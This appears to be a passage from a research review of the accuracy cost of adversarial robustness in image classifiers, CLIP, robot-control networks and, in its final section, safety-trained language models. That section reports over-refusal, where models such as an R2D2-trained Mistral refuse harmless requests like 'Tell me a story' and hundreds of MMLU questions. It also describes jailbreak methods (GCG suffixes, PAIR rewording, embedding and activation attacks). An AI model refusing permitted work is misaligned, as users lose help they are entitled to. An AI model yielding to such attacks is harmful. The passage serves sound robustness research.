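Wang, Li and colleagues didn't train vanilla networks, so we have to estimate the gap from other people's results. PyTorch lists 81.1% accuracy for the vanilla ViT-B/16, which is 8.1 points above the robust ViT-B. The gap is smaller for ViT-H only if a vanilla ViT-H, trained the same way, scores below 84.6%.

A vanilla ViT-H can do better than that with the right method. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports 87.8% for one trained only on the standard ImageNet set. The network was first trained to reconstruct images with about three quarters of each hidden, then trained to classify. The robust ViT-H, at 76.5%, is 11.3 points lower, which would mean the gap grew with size. But AdvXL didn't pre-train its networks this way. The 87.8% was the best result of any method limited to these images, so a vanilla ViT-H trained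 from scratch would score lower, and the gap could have moved in either direction.

AdvXL's use of reduced-size images in pre-training also adds to the gap. In a test with ViT-B, using full-size images throughout raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 75.5%. That is higher than the ViT-L pre-trained on reduced-size images, and it would reduce ViT-B's gap from 8.1 points to 5.6. Nobody has measured how much clean accuracy a ViT-H loses from the smaller images. The ViT-H was also pre-trained with a two-step attack, while the smaller networks were pre-trained with a one-step attack. In the test with ViT-B, a second step lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

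The effect of web-scale data is clearer. It almost certainly narrowed the gap for the ViT-H, though several points probably remain. With DataComp-1B and the final training, the robust ViT-H reached 83.9%, 3.9 points behind the ViT-H of He and colleagues. That network had far less data, and the same billion images would probably have improved it. If they had raised it to 91.0%, the best accuracy any vanilla network has reached on ImageNet, the gap would be 7.1 points. Both figures are well below the 11.3-point gap for the robust ViT-H without web data.

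Architecture also matters at this scale. With the standard ImageNet data, a ConvNeXt-B was 0.9 points more accurate on clean images than a ViT-B, but with LAION-400M, a ViT-L was 2.6 points more accurate than a ConvNeXt-L. A study that scaled up only ConvNeXts would have found a smaller benefit from increasing size and data together.

### ΔCLIP and the claim of almost no cost

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the classes. A user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the description whose vector is closest to that of the image. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a robust version, ΔCLIP, with adversarial training from the start. It is a ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B in three stages, each using larger images and more attack steps than the last. In the final stage they also doubled ε to 8/255.

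ΔCLIP has 74.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% under attack with ε = 4/255. OpenAI's original CLIP, a ViT-L, has 75.5% zero-shot accuracy and no robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that their training achieves robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance".

The vanilla model is smaller and had less data, a weakness this comparison shares with many others. OpenAI trained its CLIP on 400 million images, while DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion. ΔCLIP also learned from improved captions written by a model, and it was trained to write captions itself, which the team found to help clean accuracy. OpenAI's version for 336×336-pixel images, the size ΔCLIP uses, reaches 76.6%, so ΔCLIP is 1.8 points behind a model half its size.

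A matched comparison needs a vanilla ViT-H trained on the same images as ΔCLIP. The nearest available reference is a larger vanilla CLIP, a ViT-G, for which *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) reports 83.0% zero-shot accuracy. ΔCLIP scores 8.2 points lower, partly because it is smaller. But if robustness lowered accuracy by less than a point, a vanilla ViT-H would score below 75.8%, which is more than 7 points below the ViT-G and also below OpenAI's much smaller model at the same image size. Robustness therefore probably lowers ImageNet accuracy by several points.

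Results on other datasets vary a great deal. These are zero-shot accuracies on unaltered images:

| Dataset | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L, 336 pixels | ΔCLIP, ViT-H, 336 pixels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | −1.8 |
| ImageNet-A, images chosen to be difficult | 77.5% | 46.1% | −31.4 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 71.7% | 63.3% | −8.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 61.0% | 68.3% | +7.3 |
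| Stanford Cars, car models | 79.4% | 91.7% | +12.3 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 61.4% | 37.8% | −23.6 |

Across the paper's 15 classification datasets, ΔCLIP is ahead on eight and behind on seven, with an average difference of −2.2 points. Some of this deficit reflects the training data. A vanilla CLIP trained on LAION-400M also scores only 46.5% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that OpenAI's private dataset suits those images unusually well. The loss on EuroSAT is harder to explain by training data, because the LAION model scores 62.3% there.

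ΔCLIP does much better than models made robust after ordinary training. One such method, FARE, takes OpenAI's trained ViT-L and trains it further so that an attack changes its image vectors as little as possible. The vanilla and robust models therefore have exactly the same architecture and starting point. With training attacks of 4/255, FARE reaches 35.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy on unattacked images falls from 75.5% to 70.8% on ImageNet, from 68.9% to 43.9% on ObjectNet and from 62.6% to 18.2% on EuroSAT. Measuring the gap on ImageNet alone would miss most of that loss. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that these models overfit to ImageNet, the only dataset used in the additional training.

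LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, stayed close to its ordinary performance when it used the larger image encoder, ΔCLIP. On a common test of such questions, it scored 75.9% with ΔCLIP and 76.6% with OpenAI's encoder. Continuing adversarial training on the whole model with ε = 8/255 gave stronger protection but lowered the score to 69.4%.

### Newer robust models in several sizes

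More recent work on robust CLIP models mostly compares training methods. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tests a new method on a ViT-B, a ViT-L and a ResNet-50. The method's clean accuracy is on average 2.5 points higher than FARE's, but still below ordinary CLIP's. *LORE* (2025) sets an explicit limit on how far the vectors of unaltered images may move during robust training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust as well as its image encoder, and also reports some loss of performance on clean inputs.

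The most striking change with model size comes from *Dithering Defense* (2026), which alters the input images rather than the network. It reduces each image to a few colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that the picture stays recognisable. With three levels, this lowered the clean score of a ViT-S by 7.3 points but that of a ViT-L by only 0.3. With four levels, the ViT-L's clean score rose by 1.2 points.

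A plausible reason is that larger networks better tolerate the graininess that dithering adds to an image. This may not carry over to adversarial training, where the network has to learn new features. The defence also has to be tested against attackers who plan for the dithering, since many methods that alter the input have failed against them.

### Robots

Robots usually learn from much smaller datasets. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger networks make adversarial training practical for robots. In one task, a mobile robot uses a camera image to identify which of three hand gestures a person is making. The researchers took networks that others had trained on large image collections, trained them further on about 1,800 pictures and tested them on 459 new ones, repeating each run with five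 seeds.

The table shows the results for a weak training attack, with ε = 2/255, and for a strong one with ε = 8/255. The strong version also uses adversarial weight perturbation, which makes small harmful changes to the network's parameters during training so that it learns to tolerate them:

| Network | Vanilla | Weak attack | Gap in points | Strong attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
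| ResNet-50 | 93.5% | 76.0% | 17.5 | 41.4% | 52.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.9% | 76.1% | 9.8 | 41.7% | 44.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 75.8% | 11.4 | 41.7% | 45.5 |
| ViT-S | 94.1% | 83.3% | 10.8 | 66.6% | 27.5 |
| ViT-B | 82.3% | 84.5% | −2.2 | 80.0% | 2.3 |
| ViT-L | 85.9% | 89.6% | −3.7 | 88.9% | −3.0 |

For the vision transformers, the matched gap appears to close completely. The robust ViT-L is slightly more accurate than the vanilla one, although the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. This is partly because the vanilla network gets worse with size, falling from 94.1% for ViT-S to 85.9% for ViT-L, probably because 1,800 pictures are too few for the larger network. Someone who can choose any network would take the vanilla ViT-S, which is 4.5 points more accurate than the best robust network.

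The robust ResNets don't improve with size. Their accuracy with the weak attack is 76% at every size, so the gap narrows only because the larger vanilla networks are less accurate. A smaller matched gap is an improvement only if the vanilla network keeps its accuracy. With the strong attack, the robust ResNets reach about 41%, which a network would get by always choosing the most common gesture.

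In a second task, networks steered a simulated car. After training against strong attacks, a larger network and a vision transformer crashed less often than the small network, but none of them drove safely. Most of the networks trained without attacks completed all 200 runs in familiar weather without crashing.

The third task used a laser scanner to steer a robot around obstacles. Lechner and colleagues replaced ordinary adversarial training with a method that guarantees the robot will never drive forward into something the scanner has detected. They made the network about 16 times as large, from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.2% without the guarantee, and from 51.8% to 53.9% with the strictest version of it. The gap was 31.4 points for the smallest network and 31.3 for the largest.

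## Can the cost be cut without a larger network?

Training on generated images cut the gap of a WideResNet-28-10 by about three quarters without adding parameters. New training methods also test the idea that networks lose accuracy because they are too small. If a method raises a network's clean accuracy without lowering its robust accuracy, the network already had enough parameters for the better result, so a lack of capacity can't explain the accuracy that the method recovered. If robust accuracy falls, the method may have only traded robustness for clean accuracy, as lowering the TRADES weight would.

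### Changing the training target

Adversarial training may demand too much. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that it pushes a network to give the same answer everywhere within the attacker's reach, even where the right answer changes. They compare the usual robust error with their own version, SCORE:

$$\text{usual: } \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p(x),\,q(x')\big)\right] \qquad \text{SCORE: } \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p(x'),\,q(x')\big)\right]$$

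Here p is the true probability of each class, q is the network's estimate, and D measures how far apart p and q are. The usual error compares the network's estimate for the altered image with the true probabilities for the original, whereas SCORE uses the true probabilities for the altered image.

Suppose only two pictures exist, A and B, and an attacker can turn either into the other. They are equally common, and the correct label is "cat" for 90% of the A's and 40% of the B's. With a squared distance, the usual error is lowest when the network gives both pictures a 65% chance of being a cat. That network always answers "cat" and is right 65% of the time. The most accurate classifier answers "cat" only for A and is right 75% of the time. SCORE is zero for a network that gives the true probabilities, so it favours the more accurate classifier.

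However, AutoAttack would give the better classifier a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker can always choose a picture that the classifier gets wrong. SCORE therefore removes the trade-off partly by changing the meaning of "robust". The two errors are also identical if the true probabilities stay constant within ε of each picture, which is roughly what researchers intend when they choose ε.

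Nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph, so Pang and colleagues can't compute SCORE directly. They proved that, for suitable distance metrics, SCORE differs from the usual error by at most a constant C, which measures how much the true probabilities change across the allowed alterations. Reducing the usual error far below C raises SCORE again. In practice, they replace the standard logarithmic loss with a squared error.

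Pang and colleagues report that their networks, trained with the help of a million generated images, ranked among the best on RobustBench under AutoAttack. SCORE did much worse in a later test in *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025). On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 84.3% with plain adversarial training to 87.7%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.4% to 32.7%. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was higher, at 42.7%. TRADES with a weight of 1 did better than SCORE on both clean accuracy (87.9%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (40.3%). The settings may not have suited SCORE, because on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was 16 points below that of plain adversarial training.

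*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes unnecessarily far from the images in some directions. The paper's method, HAT, adds a "helper" image for each attacked one, as *HALO* (2025) explains. If an attack changes a colour value from 120 to 128, the helper image changes it by twice as much, to 136. The helper's label is the class that a normally trained network assigns to the attacked image. If that network classifies an attacked cat as a dog, the robust network is trained to answer "cat" at 128 but "dog" at 136. This keeps the boundary from moving far beyond the range of the attack.

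The workshop version, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training* (HAT), reports a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness, but other results make this hard to confirm. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues list HAT at 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Plain adversarial training reached 56.6% and 25.0% in their own run, but 60.1% and 23.9% in *Generalist++*, slightly better than HAT on both measures. Because these baselines differ so much, HAT could be a real improvement or just another point on the existing trade-off curve.

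*Robust Alignment* also proposes a method, RAAT. Wang and colleagues picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only a tenth of ε could flip. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, raised its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. RAAT therefore uses a weaker attack on the easily flipped images, which lie near the decision boundary. It also blends two attacked versions of each image and trains the network's output for the blend to match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions.

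Averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. Both rose, so the trade-off itself improved. But the gain in clean accuracy is small compared with the remaining gap to the 93.0% that Bunzel reports for a vanilla ResNet-18. For WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points and clean accuracy stayed at 87.5%.

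### Merging two sets of weights

Generalist, the method in *Generalist++*, trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on attacked images. Each copy can have its own learning rate and other settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta + 0.001\left(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{attacked}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

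The weight γ sets the balance between the two copies. The copies train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, both regularly restart from the merged parameters, which keeps them similar enough to average. The final network is the merged one, which is no larger than an ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues compared it with plain adversarial training, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy:

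| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, Generalist | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 89.1% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% | 91.0% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.1% | 63.0% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.7% | 66.7% | 25.6% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 65.5% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
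| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 68.9% | 38.1% | 39.6% |

Both accuracies rise in every row. Measured against Bunzel's vanilla figure, the gap for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 falls from 8.7 points to 3.9, so more than half of the original gap came from the training method, not a lack of parameters. This ResNet-18 is also as robust as the much larger WideResNet with plain training, and 1.8 points more accurate on clean images.

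However, some of the baselines look weak. On CIFAR-100, the larger network with plain training is less accurate than the smaller one, so the 9-point gain there is probably overstated. Averaging parameters during training also helps by itself. Wang and colleagues' *Robust Alignment* reports 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained with averaging and ordinary adversarial training. Generalist's clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher than that network's, but its robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower. On ImageNet, Generalist gains at most 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

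Capacity may matter even where such methods work. *TART* (2024) cites evidence that even very large networks run short of capacity in adversarial training, because the training makes them too smooth. A better method might then achieve more with the same parameters, while a larger network could waste some and still perform well.

### Training only a few of the parameters

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, limited how many parameters adversarial training could change. They started with vanilla vision transformers, found the parameters with the largest gradients under attack, and trained only those. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ViT-B with 85 million parameters:

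| Share of parameters selected | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 40.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| 7% | 82.7% | 41.7% |
| All | 85.0% | 41.2% |

Training more of a network's parameters hardly affects robust accuracy but raises clean accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. This fits the idea that a network needs extra flexibility to stay accurate while it becomes robust. But it doesn't directly test the effect of network size, because the frozen parameters still contribute to every output.

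In a matched comparison from the same experiments, full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 83.1% for ViT-S, which has 21 million parameters, and from 96.3% to 85.0% for ViT-B, which has four times as many. Both networks lost about 11 points, and their robust accuracies were within a point of each other. Errors on clean images tripled for ViT-S and quadrupled for ViT-B. In this case, the larger network hardly reduced the loss of clean accuracy, whereas changing the training objective to TRADES raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 1.2 points and its robust accuracy slightly.

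### Mixing two classifiers at test time

Another approach is to keep a vanilla and a robust classifier side by side. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities that the two assign to each class:

$$f(x) = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{vanilla}}(x) + \alpha\,f_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

The weight α is at least one half, since otherwise the vanilla classifier could always override the robust one. The method relies on the tendency of robust classifiers to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack.

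With α = 0.6, the robust classifier's probabilities get a weight of 0.6 and the vanilla classifier's get 0.4. Suppose the vanilla classifier gives "cat" 100%. If the robust classifier gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%, "dog" wins with 0.54 against 0.43. If it gives "dog" 55% and "cat" 35%, "cat" wins with 0.61 against 0.33. The vanilla classifier can therefore correct the robust one when the robust one has low confidence, but an attacker who changes only the vanilla classifier's prediction usually fails.

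Bai and colleagues strengthen this effect with a formula that shrinks the robust classifier's weaker scores and amplifies its stronger ones. They choose the formula's three constants and α together in a quick search. Neither network needs more training.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. The best single robust network at the time had 75.2% and 42.7%, so the mixture gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The result holds under AutoAttack and stronger attacks that Bai and colleagues designed for the mixture, so the mixture has a much better trade-off curve than the single network. The user can change α later to choose another point on that curve. On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, the smallest gap to the best vanilla model among the l-infinity networks in VanillaBench.

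The mixture has 499.5 million parameters on both CIFAR datasets, nearly twice as many as a WideResNet-70-16, so it doesn't reduce the loss of accuracy at a fixed size. On ImageNet it has 394.5 million parameters and reaches 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. It also benefits there from pre-training on ImageNet-21K, so its higher clean accuracy reflects more data as well as more parameters. Still, the arrangement of the parameters matters, since making a single robust WideResNet seven times as large added only 2.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

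### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial examples to make networks more accurate on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, gives a network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, as in Xie and Yuille's earlier experiment. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
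2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers and the loss on the attacked images with the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the network, whose other layers are shared.

After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers. They tested AdvProp on ImageNet with EfficientNet, a family of networks that grow from B0, with about 5 million parameters, to B7. The last column shows the accuracy on clean images with the auxiliary layers in place of the main ones:

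| Network | Vanilla | AdvProp, best attack strength | Gain in points | Gain with ε = 4/255 | Auxiliary layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 73.7% |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.9% |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 77.0% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 78.6% |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 80.5% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 82.1% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 82.7% |
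| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 83.3% |

This is one of the few direct tests of whether the effect of adversarial examples on clean accuracy depends on model size. With the attack strength fixed at 4/255, adversarial examples slightly lower B0's clean accuracy and raise B7's by 0.7 points. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be noise, but the gain never falls from one size to the next. The trend is weaker when each network uses the best of four attack strengths, because small networks do better with weak attacks.

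Not every addition to the training data produces this trend. AutoAugment, which applies distortions such as rotation to images, added 0.4 to 0.7 points at every size, with no upward trend. But AdvProp needs much more computation than vanilla training, as *Fast AdvProp* (2022) points out, so a vanilla network with the same computing budget would be a fairer baseline.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks on the same mixture of clean and attacked images with only one set of normalisation layers. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points for EfficientNet-B0 but rose by 0.6 for EfficientNet-B7. For ResNets, the loss shrank from 3.2 points with 50 layers to 1.4 with 200. Separate normalisation layers therefore help small networks most, and large EfficientNets can handle both kinds of image without them.

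The paper reports no accuracy under adversarial attack for any of these networks. AdvProp does help with harder images that no attacker has optimised. For B7, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 37.7% to 44.7% and lowered the error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 59.4 to 52.9. Neither test measures worst-case robustness, and the finished network lacks the layers that handled attacked images during training. AdvProp's gains in clean accuracy therefore don't show that a network can become robust without losing accuracy.

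The auxiliary layers probably measure the cost better, because Xie and Yuille's network was robust when it used such layers. With these layers, clean accuracy is 3.6 points below the vanilla network for B0 and 1.2 points below it for B7. The gap shrinks at almost every step up in size, but without robust accuracies for each size, it is unclear whether the larger networks are as robust as the smaller ones.

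## What does adversarial safety training cost a language model?

A robust language model refuses harmful requests even when they are disguised. Training a model to do this can make it refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) and lower its scores on ordinary tasks (the capability cost).

### Attacks without a limit

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) explains that attacks on language models, unlike attacks on images, aren't limited to small changes. The attacker can type anything, at any length, so text has no equivalent of ε. Adversarial training for images aims to keep the output stable when the input changes slightly, whereas for language models it aims to prevent certain outputs whatever the input.

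HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only, with a standard procedure for testing attacks. A trained judge model classifies each attack as successful or not, and its verdict matches human judgments about 93% of the time. An attack counts as successful if the output is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even a poor one, so a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

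Without an ε, an attack success rate is meaningful only for a particular set of attacks and scoring method. Under an older scoring method, Mazeika and colleagues could change the rate by up to 30% by letting the model write longer or shorter answers. A low rate may also mean the testers had no good attack, as happened with weak versions of PGD on images.

### Training on attacked prompts

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced R2D2, the first method of this kind to make a language model clearly more robust. It uses GCG, the attack that searches for text to add to a prompt. GCG needs about 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps improving a fixed pool of attacks:

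1. Start with a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with some attack text attached.
2. At each training step, draw eight of them and let GCG improve their attack text against the current model.
3. Train the model to answer these eight with a fixed refusal, and to make the harmful answer less likely. In the same step, train it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.
4. Every 50 steps, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

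After Mistral 7B underwent adversarial training with R2D2, GCG attacks succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The training gave less protection against attacks that work differently from GCG.

The training seemed to reduce general performance only slightly. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary chat version of Mistral 7B. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that their method preserved general performance.

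### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, made the training attack much cheaper. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words can't change by small amounts, so GCG has to try out many substitutions. Embeddings can, so an attack on them can follow the gradient, much as PGD does with pixels:

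$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\right)$$

Here x is the embedded request, δ is the change to it, and ŷ is the harmful answer that the attacker wants. Each of the ten steps makes that answer more likely. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

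In the first average, y is a refusal, and the two terms raise its probability and lower that of the harmful answer while the model is under attack. In the second average, y is a helpful answer to an ordinary request. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary conversations and instead keeps the model close to its original version.

One update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, and the whole training needed at least 299 times less computation.

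In this method, ε limits only the attack used in training. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it was set at 5% to 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. Real attackers type words and have no such limit, but the protection still largely carried over to real text. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 75% to 5%.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT, a later method that builds on this one, adds some attacks made of real text and takes about as long to run. The same paper describes a 2025 result suggesting that, for attacks that append text to a request, training on short additions protects against much longer ones. The length a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training.

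### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training alters a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, and trains the model to behave well despite the change. Researchers hope this also protects against attacks nobody has thought of, since any attack on the text has to work through the activations. In the early version, the alterations pushed the model away from good answers in general. Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version in 2024, in which the alterations push the model towards a particular harmful behaviour.

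Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the early version on Llama 2 7B. In their attack, someone edits the model's activations to remove the pattern associated with refusing. When they used each model's own pattern, a model trained with perturbed embeddings refused 38% of harmful requests. The original model, with ordinary safety training, refused 20%, and the one with latent adversarial training refused 17%, a difference within the margin of error. Latent adversarial training gave somewhat better protection when the pattern came from another model. Abbas and colleagues measured only refusals of harmful requests, so their test doesn't show how much either kind of training reduces a model's usefulness.

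### What capability tests miss

The usual measure of capability is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Testers normally give the model these questions as plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. Safety training mostly affects how a model behaves in chats, so a model could refuse nearly everything its users ask and still do well on MMLU.

Xhonneux and colleagues showed that this had happened with R2D2. They wrote 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and sent them in the chat format. They also attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, using GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request:

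| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B with R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

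(For PAIR against R2D2, the paper's text has 40% and its table 60%.)

R2D2 showed no loss on MMLU, where it scored 1.4 points above Zephyr, but it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. The size of its loss on MT-Bench depends on the baseline. It scored half a point below Mistral's own chat model, which was the original comparison, but 1.5 points below Zephyr, which started from the same base model and was trained on much of the same data. Even the comparison with Zephyr isn't fully matched, because Zephyr had a further round of training on human-style preferences.

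When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into the chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them and the ordinary Zephyr refused none. Zephyr trained with CAT, their own method, also refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests.

These models are small and old by current standards, so the figures provide little evidence about the drawbacks of current training. The problem with the tests remains, because capability tests run without the chat format can't detect refusals.

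### Tests for over-refusal

The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that, like a question about killing a frozen computer process, superficially resemble unsafe ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of these safe prompts that the model refuses.

A low attack success rate means little without such a figure. A model that answers every message with an apology has a success rate of zero. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, provide a less extreme case. They compared safety-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 learned from demonstrations of safe reasoning, while AdvChain also learned from reasoning with deliberate mistakes:

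| Version of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Success rate on HarmBench requests | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 42.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 18.0% |

RealSafe-R1 has the best success rate of the four, but it refuses two thirds of the safe prompts. AdvChain gives harmful answers slightly more often than RealSafe-R1, but it refuses only three more of the 250 safe prompts than the original model did.

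Refusals are also hard to count accurately. Zhu and colleagues counted them by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. On HarmBench requests, 81.5% of answers from a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 were harmful and 28% contained a refusal phrase. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 9.5% of the answers were harmful despite containing a refusal phrase. On safe prompts, the same method can count a helpful answer as a refusal because it includes an apology.

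OR-Bench is a much larger collection of seemingly harmful prompts, generated with language models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a study of multilingual safety training, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) checked these prompts with a judge model, which rated around 20% of them as harmful and deserving of refusal. If that is right, an ideal model would refuse 20% of OR-Bench, and a model that refuses none of it is unsafe. A model that refuses 24%, including all the harmful prompts, would wrongly refuse only 5% of the harmless ones (4 out of every 80). The 20% figure is rough because no people checked the judge's verdicts on OR-Bench. Still, small differences in refusal rates between models could come from how they treat the harmful prompts.

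### Why models refuse harmless requests

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the R2D2 model by rephrasing requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also refused harmful commands but answered some of the same requests when they were phrased politely. The model had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands that began with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions".

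Any disguise can have this effect. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful requests framed as scenes from a novel, and no harmless ones. A model that refuses every request about a novel is then always right, so training does not push it to distinguish harmful scenes from harmless ones. If 1,000 harmless requests about novels are added, the same rule is right only half the time, and the model has to use the content of the scene to do better.

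Harmless training data don't help much if their style differs from that of the harmful commands. Xhonneux and colleagues count 224 ordinary conversations among the 256 examples in each R2D2 training batch, but few of them can have looked like the harmful commands. The model could do well on both kinds of data by telling the two styles apart.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that look like the harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, turn a harmful request into a template and fill the gaps with harmless words, so the two versions share nearly all their wording.

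In reasoning models, a mistaken refusal can develop gradually. Zhu and colleagues took cases where a model started well but then wrongly refused, and had a judge model rate the helpfulness of each reasoning step from 1 to 5. The first steps averaged above 4.5. Then a doubt about safety appeared in the reasoning, each step added to it, and the ratings often fell below 2. The training demonstrations contained only flawless reasoning, so they included no examples of recovering from a mistaken doubt.

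AdvChain adds such recoveries to the training data. A stronger model rewrites existing examples of reasoning in one of two ways:

- For a harmful request, it inserts a passage that starts to justify helping, followed by one that recognises the danger and returns to a refusal.
- For a harmless request, it inserts a passage that mistakes the request for a harmful one, followed by one that corrects the mistake and goes on to help.

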